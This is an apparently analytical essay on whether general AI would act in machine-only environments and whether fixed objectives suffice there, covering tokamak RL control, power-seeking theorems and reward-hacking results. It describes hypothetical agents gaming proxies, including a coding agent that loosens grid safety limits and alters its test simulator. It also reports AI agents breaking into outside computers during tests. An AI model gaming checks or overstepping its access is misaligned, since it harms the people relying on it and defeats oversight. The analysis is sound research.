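A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Left alone, the plasma drifts into the wall, so the magnetic coils have to keep correcting its position. Automatic controllers did this before machine learning was used, but engineers had to redesign much of the control system whenever they wanted a new plasma shape.

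Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced that system with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. They combined targets for properties such as the plasma's current, position and shape into a reward. The network trained in a simulator, which stopped the run whenever the network broke a limit, such as the one on the current in a coil. It then controlled the real machine without further training, setting the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In one test it took over from a conventional controller after 0.087 seconds and moved the plasma through a series of changes by the end of the first second, when a person would barely have had time to react once.

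Researchers have since used the same approach for other tasks and on other tokamaks. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used it to avoid an instability in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applied it to the American tokamak DIII-D. In August 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* applied it to the plasma's height, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* applied it to the plasma's magnetic configuration.

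*Praxist* (2026) includes a simulated version of the task, modelled on the British tokamak MAST-U, that illustrates how little time the controller has. It adjusts 12 coil voltages every half millisecond and has to keep up to nine properties of the plasma on target. If it does nothing, the plasma's vertical displacement doubles about every 1.5 milliseconds, which is consistent with measurements on the real machine. At that rate, a displacement of one millimetre would grow to a metre in 15 milliseconds if the wall did not stop it.

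Only a machine can therefore choose the voltages, but the researchers at TCV chose the plasma's shape, set the limits and decided when the network would take over. They kept control in the sense that matters here, although none of them could have done the network's job. A system can thus remain under human control in an environment where people cannot act. However, the trading programs and the plasma controllers are narrow systems that people deliberately put in such environments, and a general system might enter them without anyone having planned it.

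### How far people can extend their reach

Many environments are closed to people only until someone develops the tools or methods to operate in them. Telescopes and radio receivers make up for missing senses, writing reduces the load on working memory, and organisations divide up work that no single person could do. Bostrom allows for this by counting an AI's ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

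People can also learn from the machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the continuation it preferred than along those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people. The first requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

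Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. One player went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while the player who had solved the most at first improved only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

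In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it to a more aggressive square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the natural one. The pawn move weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. All four players received the lesson, so they may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The concepts were also ones that a weaker network had already learned. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar or useless rather than too difficult, but the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's skill is teachable. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), called AlphaZero's extra knowledge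 "ultimately not beyond human grasp", which is more than 13 preselected concepts can establish. Teaching can build on at least some shared concepts, since *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, although it was never trained on games between people.

The grandmasters also had plenty of time to think. Lessons can help people understand what a machine is doing, but they can't teach anyone to react within a millisecond. An exchange can pause trading and a programmer can slow down a simulation, but nobody can slow down a plasma. Speed is therefore the barrier most likely to be permanent, because biology limits how fast people can react.

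A direct link between brain and computer might not make people fast enough to control a tokamak, which requires thousands of decisions a second. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, a summary of Zheng and Meister's work, suggests that such a link would still carry only about 10 bits a second, because the brain itself is the slow part. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) is more cautious, because the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies and fixed equipment. But even a connection with much more bandwidth might not help people make each decision any faster.

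The second premise is true, at least for environments that are too fast and that nobody can slow down. But people can sometimes judge afterward what a machine has done there. After each experiment, Degrave and colleagues reconstructed the plasma's shape and compared it with the target. In the test that lasted about a second, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres, against an aim of 2 centimetres or less. They could tell from ordinary measurements that the network had done what they wanted, even though no person could have done it.

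The market crashes are harder to assess. Researchers have the full record of prices and can study it for as long as they like, but they still disagree about why the crashes happened. Assessment also comes too late if the damage is permanent. Researchers can study a failed plasma experiment and run it again, but an investor who sold at the bottom of a 25-millisecond crash may not get the money back.

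## Whether competence in human environments carries over to the others

The extension step is the inference that if a system learns well wherever people can operate, it would also act in some environments where only machines can, as the third premise requires. Trading programs and plasma controllers are weak evidence for this inference, because people designed each of them for one such environment.

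To act in such an environment, the system needs the ability to do so, a reason to, and access, meaning some connection through which its actions take effect there. It can have one of these without the others. Most adults could learn to drive a train, but few have a reason to, and railway companies let hardly any of them into the cab.

### Why ability does not follow from the definition

Suppose a laboratory tests a learner only in environments that people can operate in. To save computing power, the engineers limit it to explanations that involve at most fifty quantities at once, because nothing people do has ever required more. The learner passes every test. If it then enters an environment where the right action depends on sixty quantities that it cannot consider separately, it will fail regardless of its speed or memory. This learner fully satisfies the first premise, so that premise alone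 cannot guarantee that a system will cope in other environments.

The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this point. Imagine a lamp with three switches, which have eight possible settings. A learner has tried seven of them, and the lamp came on every time. There are 256 possible rules that link the settings to the lamp, and only two of them fit these results. Under one rule the lamp comes on at the eighth setting too, and under the other it stays off. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, the learner could do no better than toss a coin. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter prove that when all rules are equally likely, every learner has the same expected error rate on cases it has not seen:

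$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of possible answers. The error rate is one half for the lamp and nine tenths if there are ten possible answers, the same as for guessing.

If machine-only environments were a uniform draw of this kind, we could infer nothing about them from success in human-operable environments. But in a world like that nobody could learn anything, and the first premise would be false as well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost all possible strings are close to incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that saves more than ten bits. Real data are usually much more regular, and a preference for simple explanations is enough for learning from regular data. "Always on" is a simpler rule for the lamp than "on except at the eighth setting", because picking out one setting from eight takes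 three extra bits. The weights in the Legg-Hutter score therefore make the second rule one eighth as likely as the first, so the learner should expect the lamp to come on with a probability of 8/9.

The laws of physics are the same in a tokamak as in a kitchen, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has some chance of success in both. Competence in human environments could therefore carry over to the others, but a particular learner may prefer only the kinds of explanation that people happen to need, as the learner limited to fifty quantities did.

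### Running a familiar environment faster

A stronger conclusion is available for environments that are simply faster versions of ones people can handle. Suppose each step of an environment $\mu$ lasts $d$ seconds, and the learner never needs more than $c$ seconds to choose an action. Suppose also that its choices depend only on what it has observed and done so far, and not on the time shown by a clock. Now run the environment $k$ times as fast and call the result $\mu_k$. The learner gets the same first observation as before, so it chooses the same first action. The environment therefore responds as it would have done at normal speed, and the same is true at every later step. The learner collects the same expected reward as long as it keeps up:

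$$V_{\mu_k}^{\pi} = V_{\mu}^{\pi} \quad \text{whenever} \quad c \le \frac{d}{k}$$

A person who responds in 0.2 seconds, which is quick even for a simple cue, can just keep up with an environment in which something happens every 0.2 seconds. A machine that responds in 0.001 seconds can keep up with an environment up to 200 times as fast. The machine also learns 200 times as fast, so it gets a month of experience in 3.6 hours.

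In an environment running at ten times normal speed, each of a person's responses is already ten steps late. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) models this kind of delay by having the environment respond at each step to the action the agent chose $n$ steps earlier. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) divides an agent's shortfall in real time into three parts, which come from having to learn, acting too seldom, and acting on old observations. The last part depends on how many steps pass while the agent computes and on how random the environment is. For example, if each step is 99% predictable, someone who has to think 10 steps ahead will foresee all of them 90% of the time, but someone who has to think 200 steps ahead will do so only 13% of the time. A pianist can play notes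 faster than she could react to them because she knows what comes next. Greater speed therefore prevents people from acting competently in an environment only if they can't plan their actions in advance.

Machines can also act on outdated observations. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the layers of a neural network can work in parallel, like stations on an assembly line, so that the network acts more often. If the network produces an action every millisecond but each observation takes 50 milliseconds to pass through all the layers, every action is based on what the network observed 50 milliseconds earlier. A large model that reasons for several seconds before each action would react more slowly than a person, even if it could read a book in the same time.

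A similar argument applies to bandwidth. Suppose a task requires a response every two seconds, and someone has to handle many independent copies of it at once. A person who needs 0.2 seconds per response can manage ten copies, while a machine that needs 0.001 seconds can manage 2,000. But 200 people could also manage 2,000 copies, so the combined task is still human-operable. It stops being human-operable only if the copies affect one another too quickly for people to consult, and then the copies are no longer independent. The machine would have to learn how they interact, and its success with a single copy does not show that it can.

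The argument is weakest for memory. Suppose account numbers appear on a screen, one every second, and someone has to say which are repeats. She would soon lose track, but with a database that looks up each number, she could still make the decision herself. A long record puts a decision beyond people only when the decision depends on thousands of entries and no summary keeps what matters. A machine could store all the entries, but it might have learned to use only short records well.

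Speed alone could let a fast learner act in some machine-only environments, but these are all sped-up versions of familiar ones. Controlling the plasma in a tokamak is not a sped-up version of anything people do by hand, so the system would need something other than speed to carry its competence over to environments like that.

### Building the means to act

People can learn to write programs and build instruments, so a system that satisfies the first premise can do both as well as people can. People have already built controllers for plasmas and programs that trade in less than a millisecond, so the system could build these too. This argument does not assume that skill in one environment carries over to another, because the first premise already includes the skill of building such tools.

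Steven Byrnes uses a version of this argument in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards, a neuroscientist, doubts that AGI makes sense. He accepts that the no-free-lunch theorem covers all possible tasks, most of which nobody cares about, and that a machine could be as general as a person. But he does not expect any single system to fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about someone's grandmother. Byrnes asks the reader to replace each task with *building a system* that does it. Folding proteins and managing traffic have little in common, but working out what kind of system would do a job and then building it takes much the same skill each time. If the AI needs to fold proteins, it can download AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. If AlphaFold did not exist, the AI could read the textbooks and try to invent it.

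Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a large computer and 30 years to build a protein-folding system. He thinks von Neumann might succeed, but does not claim to know. An AI could have further advantages, since it could copy itself, train other AIs to do what it does badly, and perhaps think 100 times as fast as von Neumann. Byrnes gets this figure by assuming that chips are 10 million times faster than the brain but that their programmers are 100,000 times worse at making the parts work in parallel.

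The tool-building argument also answers the counterexample of the learner that could consider only fifty quantities, which holds only if the learner has to work without tools. People can write programs that handle thousands of quantities, so a learner that programs as well as people do can write one too. A learner that can't write such a program has failed in a human-operable environment, so it doesn't satisfy the first premise.

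For the purposes of human control, it makes little difference whether an AI system acts directly or through something it built, because in both cases people have to answer for what happens in an environment they cannot enter. A system that builds a plasma controller may not be controlling the plasma itself, just as a person who builds an autopilot may not be flying the aeroplane. But an AI can make a new program part of itself, or start and stop it faster than a person could, and the system in the first premise may be a collection of specialists. If the system does use a separate controller, it has to give that controller an objective, and so may run into the same difficulty that people have with the system.

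The tool-building argument shows only that the system could become competent in environments for which people could build a suitable machine. That is enough for the third premise, which requires only some machine-only environments, not all of them. A stronger argument tries to cover all of them. A computer needs only a few simple operations to run any program, given enough time and memory. Intelligence may have a similar threshold, and people may have crossed it, since they can work through any set of rules with pen and paper. A system that had also crossed it could in principle learn whatever any machine can. However, some calculations that are possible in principle would take longer than the age of the universe, so this argument doesn't show that the system could become competent in all these environments in practice.

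### Whether it would have a reason

The most common reason for a system to enter a machine-only environment is that its objective is easier to achieve there. For example, a system that has to grow a client's savings has a reason to trade within milliseconds if that is profitable.

A more ambitious argument is that almost any objective would give an agent a reason to seek access to more environments. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, certain things are useful for a very wide range of final goals. The usual examples are survival, money, information and open options. More money, for instance, would help both someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to collect stamps. Access to more environments might also belong on the list, because it usually gives an agent more ways to get what it wants.

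*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives this idea a mathematical form. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle permanently in one of two places. If we ignore anything the agent earns on the way, there are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings. Switching off is best in the two cases where it earns 3, and the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places and all the rewards were different, switching off would be best in only one case in a hundred.

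Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ assigns a reward to each state, $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward any policy could collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is the geometric discount rate. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the example, switching off has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. The room has a power of about 2.67, because the better of its two places is worth 3 in four of the six cases and 2 in the other two.

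The theorems extend this to any finite set of states. State A offers at least as many options as state B if A gives access to a copy of everything B does, perhaps with the states relabelled. For any discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards then give A more power than B as give B more power than A. By a second theorem, an action that leads to more options tends to be optimal, as long as no other action leads to the same places.

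These results concern optimal policies, which real systems do not have. Turner later showed that similar tendencies appear in many decision-making procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters, and notes that useful training methods are often of this kind. The results also concern *most* reward functions, and this limitation is harder to remove because developers do not choose reward functions at random.

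In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped these values, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are also possible, three quarters of the ways of rearranging his values would favour some crime. This makes him no more likely to commit one, because he did not get his values by random rearrangement, and neither would an AI trained on well-chosen examples.

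Thorstad also tests the reasoning with an invented place called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains a great many connected states, and in each one the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If agents go where there are more options, they will go to Dreamland, and people can avoid the danger by building one. If agents are instead clever enough to see that all of Dreamland's states are worth about the same, then the number of states never mattered, and the argument that agents will avoid being switched off loses its force.

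Both objections are good, but they target the claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad remarks that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank to get it. The extension step requires much less extreme behavior. An agent might enter a machine-only environment just to do its job better, without harming anyone. Developers choose objectives deliberately, which may even strengthen the step, because they have commercial reasons to want systems that can do what people can't.

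Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to establish how much of instrumental convergence is true without relying on Turner's model of rewards. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown, except that it is not indifferent to everything. The agent always maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. One option gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent produce all the same probabilities of outcomes and some others. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. Free access to a new environment gives the agent more power in this sense, because the agent can always ignore that environment.

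Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and the result may not apply to such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with all the others should choose A, which rules that outcome out, whereas B leaves about an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose B, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Neither option is more powerful for agents in general. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will prefer.

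Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty could satisfy almost any goal, so most agents would want that position unless reaching it required too great a sacrifice or they were already doing well. The idea is much less useful for prediction in a world with many strong rivals, where no agent can get near absolute power. A system's reasons to seek more power may therefore depend on how much it could gain.

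### Access and slow experiments

Even a capable and willing system can do nothing in an environment it has no connection to. This is Luuk's central argument, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), against the idea that intelligence alone gives a machine great power. He writes an agent's effect on the world as $IKC + KC + C$, where $I$ is intelligence, $K$ is relevant knowledge and $C$ is the range of actions the agent is permitted and able to take, each measured from 0 to 1. He calls $C$ "control", though it is closer to access in the sense used here.

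If $I$ is 0.5, $K$ is 0.2 and $C$ is 0.1, the total is 0.13. Doubling the agent's intelligence, $I$, raises the total only to 0.14, while doubling its access, $C$, raises it to 0.26. Access has the larger effect by construction, because every term contains $C$. Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law. It reflects the sensible point that a brilliant system with no means of acting has no effect, but it cannot show how much access a system needs or how hard that access would be to get.

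His argument about knowledge is more substantial. A superintelligence would have to wait for experimental results like anyone else. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the results of experiments done two thousand years later. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A drug has to be synthesized, tested for toxicity and put through clinical trials that take years, however quickly someone thought of the molecule.

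Luuk tests this in a simulation. An agent looks for improvements among 100 productive hypotheses, usually mixed with unproductive ones, and some hypotheses become testable only after it has confirmed others. Intelligence is the probability $\beta$ that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are productive, the agent's chance of picking a productive one is $\beta + (1-\beta)r$. An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ is therefore at most nine times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$. It is about six times as fast if one hypothesis in 20 is productive, and less than twice as fast if half of them are.

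A perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units when each test took one. Both times amount to about nine tests, so if each test takes a month, the agent needs about nine months.

The limit of nine depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests next. A more intelligent researcher might also design one experiment that settles several questions, run many experiments at once, or find the answer in existing data. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and how earlier results combine to produce new ones. He also accepts that fast progress is possible in purely digital environments, where a test may take a fraction of a second.

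*Limits to Learning* defends a more general version of the same view. It argues that people are more capable than chimpanzees mainly because they imitate what earlier generations found out by trial and error, and that an AI depends just as much on data from trial and error. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived comfortably, because the explorers had never learned to build igloos or hunt the local animals. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could play as many games against itself as it needed. A system attempting something unprecedented in the real world would have to fail many times first, and people would probably notice.

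Prediction has limits too. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the useful forecast by only about ten days.

These limits matter most for slow environments, where someone developing a drug or predicting next month's weather has to wait for results. But environments too fast for people give feedback quickly. A system that acts every millisecond gets 3.6 million results in an hour, so it can try things at a rate no person could match, provided its mistakes do no lasting damage. It also has less need to predict; for example, a controller that corrects a plasma thousands of times a second doesn't have to know where the plasma will be tomorrow. Existing knowledge still helped with plasma control, because people had to understand a good deal of plasma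 physics before they could build the simulator for the TCV network.

Slow experiments therefore limit how quickly a system could develop new drugs or materials, but they don't keep it out of machine-only environments altogether. Restricting its access is more likely to do that. In Luuk's simulation, mandatory delays for approval cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the digital case, because the intelligent agent wasted so little time that the delays made up most of the time it still needed. He recommends separate approval for sensitive actions and physical keys that no software can turn. Developers could also divide the work among services with limited tasks, as Eric Drexler has proposed, so that no single system had wide access.

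But owners often have reasons to grant access. Luuk himself notes that companies face commercial pressure to let AI systems do more and to remove approval steps that slow them down. An exchange that allows automated trading has already given programs access to an environment where people cannot operate. A system might also get access that nobody meant to give it, as some AI agents did in 2026 when they broke into outside companies' computers during tests.

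The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that competence in human environments guarantees action in the others. But a weaker version holds, in which a system that can learn whatever people can learn, including how to write programs and build machines, could act in at least some machine-only environments, either directly or through something it had built. It probably would act in one of them if it had access and could achieve its objective better there. This is most likely in fast digital environments and in physical ones that people understand well enough to simulate, and least likely where progress depends on long experiments or where somebody reliably withholds access. The premise does not require the system to want power over people, since a developer who gives it a useful job in such an environment supplies both the reason to act there and the access.

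## What a fixed objective says about situations its authors could not assess

The fourth premise is that a fixed objective written by people does not reliably determine what good behaviour is in machine-only environments. To test it separately, suppose that the system pursues the objective people gave it, so it has not picked up a different goal in training and does not tamper with its reward.

People can judge the results in some of these environments. With the plasma in the TCV tokamak, for example, they could specify the shape they wanted and check the result. An objective can work well in such cases, even if people can't do the task themselves. It is harder to write one when people can't judge the results either, or when the results include things they never thought of.

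### Objectives that agree on every case people can judge

Suppose a man makes a will in 1970 that leaves his letters to a library and everything else to his daughter, and he never revises it. When he dies in 2010, his computer contains thousands of emails. "Letters" might mean messages on paper or messages to a particular person. Every letter he owned in 1970 fitted both meanings, so he had no reason to choose between them.

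The cases people have judged do not determine which of several objectives they meant, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a case, there are just over a million possible cases. If people had judged all but ten of them as good or bad, 1,024 objectives would still fit every judgment.

A preference for simple rules helped with the same problem in the three-switch lamp example. It helps less with objectives, because what people want may not be simple. Many people reject the very simple rule "maximise pleasure minus pain", for example.

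A judge who reads the will can ask what the man would have said about emails, because he would have understood the question and probably had an answer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers options that whoever wrote the objective could not understand. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could not think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs by these humans.

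In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. They never study anything else, so when a disease destroys the colonies, they have no idea what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, and they get great satisfaction from spearing an anteater that threatens a colony. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, then release them next to the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. By the ants' standards, this is worse than having no humans.

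The ants could not have ruled this out, because they have no concept of a farm. Nobody could explain it to them afterwards either. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where the people who wrote the objective could have foreseen this outcome.

His comparison applies only to an AI that is as far above people as people are above ants. He accepts that a system might outdo people only in some respects, such as speed, scale or engineering. Trading programs, for example, act faster than people can, but people can understand what a trade is. The ant story shows how an objective could fail completely, but not that it would do so in most machine-only environments.

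### Optimising part of what people care about

Objectives can fail in much more ordinary ways. Stuart Russell has pointed out that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables and its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

Suppose a school has two hours a day to divide between reading and music. With $x$ hours of reading and $y$ hours of music, the value of the day to the pupils is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each extra minute of a subject adds less than the one before. The school starts with an hour of each, which is the best possible division and gives a value of 2. It then hands the timetable to an agent whose objective, $\sqrt{x}$, includes only reading.

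If the agent can move only six minutes from music to reading, the value falls from 2 to about 1.997, and nobody is likely to notice. If it can move the whole hour, the value falls to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414. Under the same objective, the pupils lose about an eighth of one per cent of the value when the agent can do little and 29% when it can do a lot.

A bad objective can look good at first. If the school had started with half an hour of reading and an hour and a half of music, the value would have been 1.93. As the agent added reading, the value would have risen to 2 before falling to 1.414, while the agent's score rose throughout. *Goodhart's law*, attributed to the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

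The loss in the school stops at 29% because music cannot fall below zero and a day without it still has some value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them compete for limited resources. The agent keeps raising its objective until it can go no higher.

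They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. This need not be terrible, as the school shows. Their main theorem concerns the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world, $C(s)\le 0$ means that the available resources allow it, and $U(s)$ is its value to people. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, the agent will end in a state where $U$ is below any given level, however low, provided that the attributes the objective leaves out can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the author chose and whatever method the agent uses.

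Compactness means roughly that if the world changes too much in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Under some technical conditions, this holds, for example, if each additional unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. Whether the other condition holds depends on what the author left out of the objective, since losing all drinking water would be fatal, while losing every music lesson would only be a pity.

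Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the best result is 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the system maximises only the sum of the first two, and the others cannot fall below zero, it ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and a total of 14.1. In their simulation, optimising any two of the four eventually left people worse off than at the start.

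### When improving a proxy can never do harm

An author might hope to avoid this by finding a proxy that leaves things out but still never points in the wrong direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected reward by the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

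$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if an agent could score higher on it while doing worse on the true objective. If no policy change would have this effect, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner.

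That changes once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability one half, scores 0.5 by the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in exactly the same order as the true reward or rate them all equally, which makes it useless. The exception is when the true reward rates all policies equally, so no proxy can do harm. The result still holds for only the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, so a very capable agent does not avoid the problem.

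If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this second theorem by requiring that the policies differ in more than one way. If the robot's only choice is how often to clean the attic, every objective rewards more cleaning, rewards less cleaning or scores all frequencies equally, so no useful proxy lies between the right ranking and the wrong one.

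These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and their definition of unhackability is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but nobody need worry that a dishwashing robot will learn that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a hackable proxy might never lead to hacking. They also cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

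*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what people worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the best policy by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans one room on some days and none on others. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is not hackable by this definition, because a robot that follows it perfectly cleans two rooms every day.

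Even under this weaker standard, the author has to compare the result with the reference policy using the true reward. Nobody can do that in an environment where people cannot assess what happened.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an author would have to put into an objective to make it safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, but a reward for copying what doctors do is not, because it scores actions. Their argument applies whether the author writes the objective in code or a neural network learns it from human judgments.

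In their model, people's true preferences give each outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The author writes a proxy for these preferences without knowing what environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\overline{V}$ is the highest expected true reward a fully capable agent can achieve while optimising an objective that contains no such information. This agent might rearrange the whole world to match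 a random pattern. They expect $\overline{V}$ to be close to zero and $V_0$ to be much higher.

They call performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines, specifically between $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$, where $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. If the threshold is $V_0$ itself, any performance worse than the harmless robot's counts as catastrophic, so a catastrophe in this sense need not be anything like extinction.

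Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will probably never write a change that anyone accepts. Suppose instead that it is superintelligent and its objective is to reduce the number of outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The number of outages falls until there is a catastrophic blackout.

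An author who foresaw this could forbid it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to forbid in advance, and their main theorem puts a number on this. It makes two assumptions besides those above. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so that knowing how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about another. What people want is also independent of what turns out to be possible. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then satisfy

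$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

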